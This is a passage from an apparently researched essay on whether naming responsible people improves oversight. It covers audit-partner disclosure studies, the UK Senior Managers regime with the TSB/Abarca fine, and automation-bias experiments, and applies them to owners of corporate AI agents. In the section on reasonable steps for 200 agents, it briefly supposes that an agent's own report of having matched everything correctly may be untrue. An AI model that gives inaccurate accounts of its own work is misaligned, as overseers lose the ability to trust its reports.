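Comparing audits before and after a rule doesn't isolate the rule's effect, because the economy and accounting standards change too. Researchers therefore often use difference-in-differences. They measure the change among companies the rule affected and subtract the change over the same period among companies it didn't affect.

In an invented example, a rule makes the names of some companies' audit partners public, and the average number of errors in those companies' accounts falls from 10 to 8.

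| | Errors before | Errors after | Change | Estimated effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with newly named partners | 10 | 8 | −2 | |
| Comparison group A | 9 | 7 | −2 | None |
| Comparison group B | 9 | 9 | 0 | 2 fewer errors |

A researcher who used group A would conclude that the rule did nothing, since errors fell just as much without it. With group B, the rule seems to have prevented two errors per company. The method assumes that, without the rule, errors at the companies subject to it would have changed by the same amount as in the comparison group, even if the two started at different levels. Researchers can check whether the two moved together in earlier years, but they can't observe what would have happened later without the rule.

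Real studies can't count every error, so they use indirect signs of audit quality, often discretionary accruals. A company records an accrual at a different time from the cash payment, as when it records a sale in December that the customer pays for in February. Many accruals are estimates, such as how many customers will never pay, and managers can skew them to make profits look better. Researchers predict a company's accruals from figures like its sales and equipment, and treat the unexplained remainder as discretionary. A large remainder may mean that managers manipulated the accounts and the auditor let them, or only that the company had an unusual year.

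### Signatures in Britain and the Netherlands

British audit partners had to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared the last year before the change with the first year after it, both for British companies alone and against companies in the United States and other European countries. It generally found better audits and higher fees. *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality* (Dao and colleagues, 2019) lists those improvements: discretionary accruals fell, companies became less likely to meet an earnings target, auditors expressed reservations in more of their reports, and earnings figures became more informative.

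The effect on accruals was surprisingly large for a signature requirement. Cunningham and colleagues cite a difference-in-differences estimate of 0.041, or about 4% of a company's assets. The American companies in their own study had average discretionary accruals of 10.6% of assets before the US rule, so an effect of that size would have cut that average by more than a third.

The signature may not have caused all of the change. *Audit-related provisions*, a guide from ICAEW, a British professional body for accountants, describes a new criminal offence, punishable by an unlimited fine, for auditors who knowingly or recklessly include misleading material in a report. The offence applied to accounting periods that began on or after April 6, 2008. A financial year that began that day ended in April 2009, so the offence and the signature first applied to the same set of accounts. Difference-in-differences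 can't separate two changes that affect the same companies at the same time. The offence may not have worried many partners, because the government thought recklessness would be very hard to prove, but it makes the British case a less clean test of whether naming the partner had an effect.

The result also depends on how researchers analyze the data. Liu (2020), in *Real and accrual-based earnings management*, studied British companies that had narrowly met an earnings target, the ones most likely to have manipulated their figures. Liu found no significant change in their accruals after the signature rule, and no increase in "real" manipulation, such as cutting research spending to raise this year's profit. When Liu stopped controlling for other kinds of manipulation, the fall in accruals that Carcello and Li had reported reappeared.

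*The facade of accountability* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from Carcello and Li. It compares British companies with those in four European markets that had introduced signatures earlier, and finds that discretionary accruals and real manipulation both increased in Britain. It interprets the signature as a symbol that companies used to look well audited while they kept manipulating their figures, but higher accruals don't show that motive. The rule also took effect during the financial crisis, which could easily have affected British companies differently from those elsewhere. Carcello and Li's comparison has the same problem.

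In the Netherlands, where partners had no tradition of signing, the government began requiring signatures before Britain did. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, compared Dutch audits before and after the change, and with British audits. They found no substantial change on several measures of quality. This did not appear to be for lack of data, since their tests suggested that any effect was too small to matter economically.

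### A form in the United States

By the time the United States adopted its rule, the PCAOB had given up on requiring the partner's signature. In 2011 it proposed that the audit report name the partner in a separate sentence, and in 2015 it moved the name out of the report and onto Form AP. Steven Harris, a board member who believed signing would give partners a stronger sense of responsibility, supported the form as a compromise.

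The rule applies to audit reports issued on or after January 31, 2017. Calder's firm normally has 35 days to file the form after the report first appears in a document filed with the SEC, the US securities regulator, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Improving the Transparency of Audits* (2016). Another partner or an authorized officer can sign the form for the firm. Calder's name then appears on the PCAOB's website, but the audit report needs only the firm's signature.

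Cunningham and colleagues compared companies whose audit reports came out in the first five months of the rule with the same companies a year earlier. Discretionary accruals fell slightly, by 0.5% of assets, and a score that estimates the risk of misstated accounts also fell slightly. Fees rose by about 4%, and auditors seemed to misjudge companies' internal controls slightly more often.

To test whether the rule had caused any of this, the researchers used two main comparison groups. The first was large companies that had already identified their audit partner at the annual shareholder meeting and posted the recording or transcript online. The second was companies whose audit reports came out in the seven months before the rule took effect. As a further check, the researchers used British companies, whose audit partners had been signing audit reports since 2009.

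Most of the apparent effects disappeared. Eight of the nine quality measures showed no significant effect relative to either main comparison group. The exception was that companies with newly named partners became quicker to record bad news in their earnings than good news. Accruals fell by an estimated 0.3% of assets relative to the large companies, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 1.9% to a rise of 1.4%. A small improvement is therefore possible, but even the largest fall in that range is less than half the British estimate.

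There is some sign of an effect in the riskiest audits, which an average can hide. Accruals fell at companies with serious weaknesses in their internal controls and at those with a higher risk of lawsuits, whichever of the two groups the researchers used. But the other measures of quality didn't clearly improve at these companies. The researchers tested eleven characteristics of companies and auditors, so one or two results like this could have arisen by chance.

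Studies that find a clearer benefit tend to have a weaker comparison. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, report that audit quality and fees rose in the first year and that audits finished sooner. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an earlier version of that paper compared companies only with their own past. *Does the Disclosure of an Audit Engagement Partner's Name Improve the Audit Quality?* (2021) follows companies for up to three years on each side of the rule. It finds improvements among American companies, but they lose statistical significance when British companies are the comparison, so its conclusion that the rule probably improved audits seems too strong.

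The 2021 study also shows how hard it is to measure audit quality. The share of companies that had to correct their published accounts rose from 5.2% to 6.3% in the first year. The rise could be a bad sign, if more accounts had been wrong, or a good one, if more independent auditors were finding old mistakes.

### Two comparison groups, two answers on fees

Whether the American rule seems to have made audits more expensive depends on the comparison group. The figures below come from Cunningham and colleagues' estimates, which adjust for differences such as company size. The percentages are approximate.

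| Comparison group | Fees where the partner was newly public | Fees in the comparison group | Estimated effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies that had already named the partner | +3.5% | −1.1% | +4.6% |
| Companies with audit reports shortly before the rule | +3.8% | +4.7% | −0.9%, not statistically significant |

Fees at the affected companies rose by nearly the same amount in both rows. Only the comparison changed, and with it the answer.

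Neither group is ideal. Companies that put their shareholder meetings online may differ from others in ways that affect their audit fees, and the researchers found only 167 that named the partner in 2016. The companies with earlier reports end their financial years at different times, and their partners knew the rule would apply to them within a year. If those partners were already working more carefully, the comparison would hide part of the effect. But fees did not increase in the British comparison either, so a general rise in prices is probably the better explanation.

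### Why the results differ

The audit firms say American partners were already under enough pressure that publishing their names added little. A partner's firm reviewed her work, the PCAOB could penalize her personally, and investors could sue. Britain doesn't allow class action lawsuits, so British partners may have had less to fear before the naming rule and more reason to change after it. This explanation fits the American result well, though it is also convenient for the firms, which had opposed the rule.

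Another possibility is that signing matters more than appearing in a database. If Calder has to sign her own name under an opinion, she has a reason to hesitate just before she releases it, which she wouldn't have if a colleague could file a form several weeks later. The PCAOB's original proposal relied partly on this effect, and the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders, argued that a separate form would be weaker.

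Neither explanation fits the Dutch result well. Dutch partners signed in person, and Blay and colleagues consider the Dutch legal and accounting environment similar to the British one. If either a signature or lighter legal pressure were enough, Dutch audits should have improved too. It seems more likely that the British effect was smaller than the first estimate, or that part of it came from the criminal offence or the financial crisis.

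Partners may also have reacted in opposite ways. A model by Carcello and Santore, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, predicts that partners whose names are public will collect more evidence than is worthwhile. *Audit Partner Identification*, by Deng, Kim and Ye, presents a model in which partners cut their fees aggressively to advance their careers. If both happened, average fees could have changed little even though many partners changed their behavior. These are predictions from theory, though, and the studies of actual fees don't establish that either happened.

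A public name puts pressure on a partner only if somebody looks at it. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024), early studies found no significant market reaction when the PCAOB released the forms. Later research, reviewed in the 2021 study, found a slight response by the third year of filings. In Britain, where the name is in the report itself, *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information Environment* (2017) found that more analysts began to follow companies after the change, compared with France, Germany and the Netherlands. Naming the partner can apparently benefit outsiders even if it doesn't make the partner more careful.

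### From audit partners to agent owners

None of these studies involved AI agents, so applying them to agents requires care. Calder's firm and her client always knew that she was responsible, and the rules disclosed this to everyone else. An agent inventory instead usually shows people inside the company who is responsible, often for the first time, and outsiders never see it. The studies therefore give little reason to expect that publishing the names of agents' owners to customers would improve supervision, and they don't test what happens when colleagues first learn who is responsible for an agent.

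They also don't test what happens when a company gives someone a job that nobody had before. If Joan Pettifer already checks the invoice agent and answers for its mistakes, adding her name to an inventory is much like filing a Form AP and would probably change little about how she works. If nobody was checking the agent and the company now gives her that task and two hours a month for it, supervision could improve a great deal, but mainly because of the task and the time, which the inventory would only record.

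It is hard to predict how being named will affect a sponsor, because the role differs from an audit partner's. A partner is an expert who directs the work and can order more checks or refuse to approve the accounts. A sponsor in Microsoft Entra may not understand how the agent works and can't change its settings, so even a sponsor who feels strongly responsible may not control it any better. But most sponsors have no regulator inspecting their work and no investors who might sue them, so being named could affect them more than it affects partners. Audit data can't show which of these differences matters more.

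Comparing agents that have owners with agents that don't can mislead a company about the effect of naming owners. Dao and colleagues found lower discretionary accruals at American companies that disclosed the partner's name before they had to, but those companies may have been better run to begin with. Similarly, a careful department is likely both to name owners for its agents and to limit the agents' permissions. A company could instead name owners in a randomly chosen half of its departments in January and in the rest in July. If unused permissions fell by 30% in the January group and by 25% in the other group before July, naming owners would account for only about five percentage points of the fall.

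An agent inventory could also usefully copy how Form AP tracks partners who change firms. Each partner has a ten-digit number, which her firm uses on every form that names her. If she leaves, the firm can't reassign the number, and her new firm has to list it beside her new one. Investors can therefore connect her to her earlier audits. If an agent inventory simply replaces Carol Whitby's name with the finance director's, it no longer shows that she was responsible when the agent made a mistake in August. Keeping past owners, with dates, would prevent the director from being blamed for a mistake made before he took over.

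Even public records need someone to check them. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Fines Four Accounting Firms for Failing to File Form APs* reports that the firms filed the missing forms only after the regulator acted. The same publication's *PCAOB Releases New Resource for Auditors on Form AP* reports that PCAOB staff still find many deficiencies in the forms they receive, including wrong information about which other firms took part in an audit. An audit firm files one form for each report, and its regulator enforces the rule. A company with thousands of agents and no outside inspector should expect more errors in its inventory.

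## British bank managers: a personal duty backed by penalties

Rules on audit partners mostly made their names public without adding new duties, but British regulators went further with bank executives. Since March 2016, every senior manager at a British bank has had a written list of responsibilities, and regulators can fine her personally if she doesn't take reasonable steps to meet them.

Two regulators run this system, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the financial safety of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat their customers.

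### Who answers for what

The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) traces the regime to a parliamentary commission, which reported in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided accountability around the 2008 financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The commission wanted an identifiable person to be responsible for each important job.

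A regulator must therefore approve each senior manager before she takes up the role, and she must have a statement of her responsibilities. Banks have to assign certain responsibilities, such as outsourcing and whistleblowing, to at least one senior manager. Each bank also keeps a management responsibilities map, which shows how it divides up its management. Each year, the bank itself certifies that staff below the senior managers who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

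Suppose a bank's AI agent wrongly rejects refund claims from fraud victims. The map probably wouldn't mention the agent, but it would show which executive answers for complaints and which for technology. An investigator could use an agent inventory to find someone who knows the agent, but only if somebody had registered it. Even an unregistered agent would fall within some executive's area on the map. A bank would need both, because an executive who answers for all its technology may never have heard of the agent.

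### When a manager leaves

The regime imposes a formal handover duty, and most companies have no equivalent for their agents. Under the FCA's rules, a bank must take all reasonable steps to give a new senior manager, by the time she starts, the information she could reasonably expect to need. The bank must also have a written handover policy and keep records of the steps it took. The FCA's guidance suggests that the departing manager contribute to the handover material, which should include judgment and opinion as well as facts.

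A handover like this would probably have told Carol Whitby's successor why her reconciliation agent could only post corrections of up to $50. The duty falls on the bank rather than the person leaving, so it applies even if Whitby leaves suddenly or on bad terms.

The rules also limit how long a post can go without an approved holder. In 2020, a bank could cover a temporary and reasonably unforeseen vacancy for up to 12 weeks without regulatory approval. Some firms told the PRA that the regime had improved their handovers, but they offered this as an example, and the evaluation does not measure the improvement.

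The handover duty covers senior managers but not the employees below them who own individual agents. A bank could therefore comply fully and still lose track of 30 agents when the analyst who owns them leaves.

### Reasonable steps and the burden of proof

Parliament passed a harsher version of this duty in 2013. If a bank broke a rule, the senior manager responsible for that area would have been guilty of misconduct unless she could prove that she had taken reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The government dropped this reversed burden of proof in October 2015, before it took effect.

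Under the duty that replaced it, the regulator has to prove that the bank broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where it happened, and that she didn't take the steps someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take. Separate conduct rules require senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business compliant, and to delegate with care.

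The change matters most when records are missing. Under the original plan, a careful manager could have lost her case just because she had kept no notes. Now the regulator has to show what she failed to do. She still has good reason to keep notes, but less reason to produce paperwork purely to defend herself.

### The fine on Carlos Abarca

TSB, a British retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, used to run on the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds. Its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, wanted to move it to a new platform that Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, would build and operate. TSB switched over the weekend of April 20–22, 2018. The data moved successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and so did technology in the branches. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) reports 1.9 million affected customers and at least eight months of disruption.

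Carlos Abarca was TSB's chief information officer. His statement of responsibilities covered the bank's technology and the design and management of the migration. He was also responsible for the relationship with SABIS, whose Spanish arm he had run before joining TSB. In the bank's register of major risks, he was the named owner of the risk that the migration would cause instability.

The problems came mainly from faulty configuration, capacity and code, and SABIS was responsible for building and testing the platform. The case against Abarca concerned what he accepted as proof that the platform was ready.

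| Date in 2018 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 5 | SABIS writes to Abarca that it is confident the platform will be ready, though some tests remain. Three of four critical subcontractors have sent confirmations. |
| April 10 | The fourth confirmation arrives on the day the board meets to decide whether to give up the option of staying on a copy of Lloyds' system. |
| April 17 | SABIS finishes the remaining tests. Abarca attests that SABIS is prepared and that its confirmation "can be relied upon". |
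| April 18 | The board considers a 972-page memo recommending the migration. Abarca's attestation covers SABIS in one paragraph, and the board papers don't include SABIS's letter. |
| April 20–22 | TSB migrates. |

The PRA objected that the letter partly described what SABIS expected to happen, not what it had done. All but one of the subcontractors' confirmations listed unfinished tasks or tests. Abarca didn't ask for updated confirmations or check whether SABIS had critically examined its subcontractors' assurances. This was a serious gap because SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors, and TSB had no contracts with them that let it demand answers directly.

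Abarca also had earlier warnings. TSB had moved a few services ahead of the rest, including its mobile app and cash machines, and each had problems. In some cases, testing had missed a defect and recovery was too slow. He helped write a report on these problems in October 2017, but he never made sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could handle the full migration.

The PRA held him to account for a supplier's work on the grounds that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities". He could leave building and testing to SABIS, but he was responsible for checking SABIS. The PRA found no dishonesty or recklessness. It set the penalty at £116,600, which was 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled early. It had already fined TSB £27 million before a similar discount.

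The PRA found that Abarca's failings contributed to the disruption, but its decision doesn't establish that better checks would have prevented the failure. If he had asked SABIS for another letter, he might have received one that was just as confident and wrong. The standard the PRA applied concerns the quality of the checks, not whether they would have worked.

### Whether bankers behave differently

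The main evidence on behavior is the PRA's 2020 evaluation, which surveyed a sample of 140 banks and insurers, as well as individual senior managers. Of the 117 senior managers who answered, 94% said the regime had meaningfully improved the industry's behavior, as did 96% of the firms. About 70% of the PRA's own supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

The survey's main weakness, which the PRA acknowledges, is that a regulator asked firms it supervises whether its own rules worked. The question also concerned behavior in the industry generally, so a manager could say yes without having changed anything she did. Lindsay Reid, in *A recent PRA report on SMCR provides feedback on the regime*, objects that the sample covered less than 10% of the roughly 1,500 firms the PRA regulates. This is a smaller problem because, if the sample was representative, 117 answers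 would put the true figure within about five percentage points of 94%.

The FCA's own earlier review has a similar limit. Worksmart, a compliance company, summarizes the review in *FCA's SMCR Stocktake Report*, which describes interviews with 45 people at 15 banking firms, along with trade associations and regulators' staff.

Employees' views are probably better evidence than their bosses'. The evaluation cites a survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, in which the share of employees who believed their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The rise is encouraging, but the regime had already begun in 2016, the group of employees changed between surveys, and the survey had no comparison with firms outside the regime.

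The data on pay are less encouraging. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious incidents after which they cut someone's bonus. They made these cuts under older pay rules, and the PRA could not confirm that the regime had added anything to the practice.

None of this evidence compares banks' risk-taking before and after 2016 with that of similar firms the regime didn't cover. Such a study would be possible because most firms that only the FCA regulates didn't join until December 2019. A researcher could compare customer complaints or rule breaches at banks with those at mortgage lenders that weren't banks. Insurers would be a poor comparison group, since their managers came under a similar scheme in the meantime. Even a clear improvement wouldn't show whether naming managers, giving them duties or threatening them with fines had caused it, because all three began together.

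Fines have been rare. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* reports that by September 2020 the FCA had opened 34 investigations under the regime, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine. The PRA had opened investigations into 26 individuals since January 2016, but the completed cases mostly concerned older rules. The law firm Macfarlanes called Abarca's fine the first it knew of for an individual's conduct under the regime. This conflicts with the FCA's count of one earlier fine, perhaps because that fine was for breaking a rule that applies to all bank staff. Both regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, on that basis in 2018 after he tried to identify a whistleblower.

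The small number of fines could mean that managers became more careful, or that they have little to fear. Fines are also only part of how the regime works. When the PRA finds a problem at a bank, it increasingly asks in writing which senior manager will fix it. The named manager then has to report back to the regulator, which gives her a reason to act long before anyone considers a fine. Most agent owners don't have to answer to anyone in a similar position.

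### How the regime applies to AI

Britain has no special rules for AI in banking. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) explains that the FCA expects firms to manage AI risks under existing rules, including this regime. Jessica Rusu of the FCA confirmed in The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) that the regime would apply to banks' use of AI agents.

That left managers unsure what they had to do. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for clearer guidance in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), and asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers. According to Aveni's *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells compliance software, the committee's report quotes David Geale of the FCA as saying that individuals are "on the hook" for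 harm that AI causes to consumers.

The FCA promised further guidance and published examples of good and poor practice on October 19, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). The examples cover the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and firms' ability to withstand disruption. Rundle (2026) complained in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* that the examples did little to clarify what regulators expect, though he wrote this before the FCA updated the page on December 1. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect enforcement to follow because the FCA had found failings in how more than 200 firms used AI.

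The FCA added a page on AI agents on November 24. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whether the firm built the system or bought it. Firms should be able to show that they understand a system's degree of autonomy, the risks it creates and how they would control those risks in real time and under stress. This is more useful than a general reminder that managers are accountable, but it doesn't specify how many outputs a manager should check or how often.

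Some older methods of checking AI models may not work for agents. Aveni reports that several firms told the Bank of England in February that they could no longer validate AI models by understanding their internal workings. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the Mills Review, an FCA-commissioned study of AI in finance, describes the existing framework as a strong foundation but predicts that the senior managers regime will come under pressure as AI begins to act for firms and customers.

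### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a danger in making a person answer for an automated system. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that people often blame the human nearest to such a system, even if that person had little control over it. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame.

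One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice crystals blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. They made serious mistakes, but years of flying with automation had given them little practice at this.

The owner of an AI agent could easily end up in the same position after a supplier changes the model without asking her.

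The reasonable-steps standard is a good reply in principle, because it ties blame to what a person in that position could have done. Abarca couldn't fix SABIS's code, but he had months to act, whereas the pilots had minutes. He chaired the committee overseeing the migration's delivery and had already played a key part in postponing it once. He could have asked for better evidence or told the board what was missing. TSB was also fined much more than he was, so it is hard to argue that he took the blame on the bank's behalf.

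On balance the fine seems fair, because the PRA criticized him for things that he in particular had agreed to do, and the others who examined the migration relied on him to vouch for SABIS. His defenders could answer that those others included risk staff, internal auditors and the board, and that outside consultants wrote more than 40 reports on the migration, so fining the person whose name is beside the risk may look too convenient.

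The standard protects people less when nobody knows in advance what counts as reasonable. After a failure, the missing check looks obvious, and a regulator may underestimate how many other checks seemed just as urgent at the time. A manager can respond by collecting signatures that would look good in an investigation but don't make the system safer.

The reasonable-steps test also protects people only when their accusers have to apply it. Joan Pettifer's employer could blame her for the invoice agent's mistakes without proving that she failed to take reasonable steps. A company that names owners could adopt the test in its own policy and, before disciplining an owner, ask what she knew, what she could change and how much time she had.

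### Reasonable steps for 200 agents

PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far* notes that the regime already allows for delegation, outsourcing and complex technology, as long as the accountable person understands the risks and oversees them effectively. A manager who owns 200 agents therefore doesn't have to read everything they produce. No regulator has set out what she must do, but the Abarca decision suggests an answer by analogy.

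Spending 15 minutes a month on each of the 200 agents would take her 50 hours. Setting the time for each agent according to its risk takes fewer hours and is easier to defend, but she would first need to know which agents could do serious harm.

| What the agent can do | Agents | Review of each | Hours per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move money or decide something about a customer | 10 | 1 hour a month | 10 |
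| Change the company's records | 40 | 15 minutes a month | 10 |
| Only read or draft | 150 | 10 minutes twice a year | About 4 |

This comes to about 24 hours a month, or three working days. The numbers are illustrative. The plan fails if an agent in the last row gains permission to make payments and nobody tells her, so she would need an automatic alert whenever an agent's permissions change.

For the ten riskiest agents, she should ask for evidence of what has happened rather than predictions. Suppose the supplier replaces the invoice agent's model with a new version and writes that it expects no loss of accuracy. Abarca accepted that kind of assurance. The technical administrator should instead run the new version on 300 old invoices, including 20 known forgeries, and show the owner the results before the switch. She doesn't need to understand the model to see that it missed four of the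 forgeries. She also shouldn't rely on the agent's own report that it matched everything correctly.

After an incident with one agent, she should also check the others that share its template. TSB treated the early failures of its mobile app and cash machines too much as separate problems.

If her employer gives her eight hours a month instead of 24, she can't do all this. The reasonable step is then to tell her manager in writing which agents nobody is checking, and to ask for more time, fewer agents or tighter permissions. If he refuses, she has probably done what a person in her position could do, and the responsibility should move to him. A British bank's senior managers must take reasonable steps when they delegate, and an executive who gives one employee 200 agents and no time to oversee them would struggle to show that he did.

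## Experiments on people who answer for automated systems

The British rules for bank managers introduced names, duties and fines together, but psychologists can test such measures separately in a laboratory. They give people an automated system that sometimes makes mistakes, tell a randomly chosen half that they will have to explain their decisions, and compare how many mistakes each half catches. Most of these experiments predate AI agents, and many used students instead of managers. Even so, the participants' situation is closer than an auditor's or a banker's to that of Joan Pettifer, who answers for software that is usually right.

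### Automation bias in a simulated cockpit

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports or recommends instead of checking it. It produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, a supplier bills twice for one delivery, the invoice agent doesn't flag the duplicate, and the payments clerk misses it too. In a commission error, a person follows the system without checking other information, or even though that information contradicts it. For example, the agent marks an invoice as ready and the clerk releases it, although the delivery record shows that nothing arrived.

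*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centered while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and the map never were.

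Of the six events that the aid missed, students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44, and students without it overlooked 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and only one student resisted all six. Even so, the aid raised the average number of correct responses from about 84 to 89 out of 100, because it helped whenever it was right.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses one account of the bias as excessive trust and another as a mental shortcut. The students' behavior fits the shortcut account better, since they followed the aid even though they thought it was wrong almost one time in five. Warning an owner that her agent makes mistakes may therefore not be enough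 to make her look for them.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used the same kind of flight task in *Accountability and automation bias* to test whether having to answer for the work would reduce automation errors. Students who expected to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer of these errors than students who didn't expect to justify anything. Having to justify a narrower part of the job, such as tracking the target or responding quickly, did not have the same effect. If Pettifer's employer asks her only whether suppliers got their money on time, she has a reason to keep the agent fast but no particular reason to look for forgeries.

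The benefit doesn't appear in every study. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots in simulated flights and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check the automation more often, but that feeling wasn't randomly assigned, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Making the pilots accountable may have had no significant effect because they already felt about as accountable as they could, like the audit partners whose names American regulators made public.

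The aid's reliability may also matter. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors unless they were accountable. Accountability seems to have helped most when the aid made many mistakes. Errors are harder to catch when an agent gets one invoice in 500 wrong, because a careful owner can check for weeks and find nothing.

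*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which participants used a dashboard with AI recommendations to decide which job applicants should go forward. Some received general information about the system, some read that it could make errors, and some read that they were responsible for the decision, which is close to what an inventory tells a named owner. The warning about errors led people to check more. The statement about responsibility did not, although the researchers had expected it to. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants.

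Reminding people that they are responsible is a weaker measure than having them expect an interview, which may explain why the reminder failed here while accountability worked on the students in the cockpit. The email that tells a finance director he has inherited a departing employee's agents is much more like the reminder than the interview. A company could easily improve the email by adding a recent example of an agent's mistake, such as "in May this agent posted 12 bank charges to the wrong account."

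### When having to explain makes people think

Accountability can also make decisions worse. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when it reduces biases, has no effect on them or amplifies them. Tetlock later told Beck (2017) that accountability almost always influences decisions, but that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" make people more self-critical.

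In an earlier experiment (*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, 1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger asked 325 people for their opinions on four political issues, including capital punishment and university tuition. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts before committing to a position, and half did so afterwards.

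People who knew the other participant's views moved their own toward them. People who had already committed themselves to a position mostly thought of reasons why they were right. People who didn't know the other participant's views and had not yet taken a position thought in a more balanced way and tried to anticipate objections, which is the only one of these reactions a company wants from an agent's owner.

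Political opinions are very different from access permissions, but a sponsor asked to renew an agent's access can easily end up in either of the less useful situations. Suppose the invoice agent's permission to email suppliers is about to expire. If Pettifer knows that the finance director is proud of the agent, the easy answer is to renew. She also asked for the agent and approved its access last time, so she has in effect already taken a position, and having to defend the renewal might only improve her arguments for it.

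*Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with professional staff from several advertising agencies. Being accountable could lead them to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, even when it wasn't the most accurate. In an experiment on stock investments that Tetlock ran with a colleague, people who were accountable for a choice that turned out badly for unforeseeable reasons were especially likely to insist that they couldn't have known and to play down how much control they had had. An owner who expects blame after an incident may similarly focus on showing that the agent was under someone else's control. This may well be true, which makes the excuse hard to judge.

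### Answering for the process or for the result

A company can ask an owner to explain how she reached a decision (process accountability) or judge her by how it turned out (outcome accountability). Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that laboratory experiments generally favor process accountability. People who had to explain their methods searched for information more thoroughly, judged probabilities better and were less likely to keep spending on a failing project.

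At renewal, judging by the outcome is also a problem because outcomes depend heavily on luck. The invoice agent could go a quarter without a costly mistake even though nobody had looked at it, or make one the day after a careful review. Asking Pettifer what she checked, rather than whether anything went wrong, distinguishes these cases. The British test of reasonable steps follows the same logic.

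Patil and colleagues give two reasons why the advantage of process accountability may be smaller in a company than in a laboratory. First, participants in the experiments usually didn't know which methods their evaluators approved of, so they had to think about what a good method would be. Companies tend to have an approved procedure, which employees can follow without thinking. Second, the experimenters often promised the process group an interview but gave the outcome group only a bonus for good results. The interview may have made people feel that their opinions mattered, which could explain part of the process group's advantage.

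Even laboratory experiments do not always find a benefit. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen found none in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*. Patil and colleagues also cite work in which outcome accountability did better on tasks that called for an overall impression instead of step-by-step analysis, and in which it pushed people to look for better methods than the approved one. Deciding whether an agent's emails are damaging relations with a supplier probably calls for an overall impression.

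Process accountability seems the better default for access renewals, as long as the company doesn't reduce it to filling in a form. The table applies the findings to Pettifer's renewal. None of these studies concerned access reviews, so applying their laboratory findings to agents is an inference.

| | A renewal that encourages self-justification | A renewal that encourages thought |
|---|---|---|
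| When she learns that she must explain | After she has clicked "renew" | A week before she decides |
| What she knows about the reviewer's opinion | The finance director wants to keep the agent | The reviewer has expressed no opinion |
| Her earlier commitments | She requested the agent and approved it last time | A colleague who did neither also examines it |
| What the reviewer asks | "Has anything gone wrong?" | "What did you check, and what would a problem have looked like?" |
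| The tone | "Justify this access" | "Help us understand why it needs this access" |

The reviewer also needs to know enough to recognize a poor answer. A reviewer who has never seen the dashboard would accept "I looked at the dashboard." A company with thousands of agents couldn't hold such a conversation about every renewal, but it could hold one about one in twenty, picked at random. If Pettifer doesn't know which of her renewals will be picked, she has some reason to prepare for all of them.

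### Checking without finding the fault

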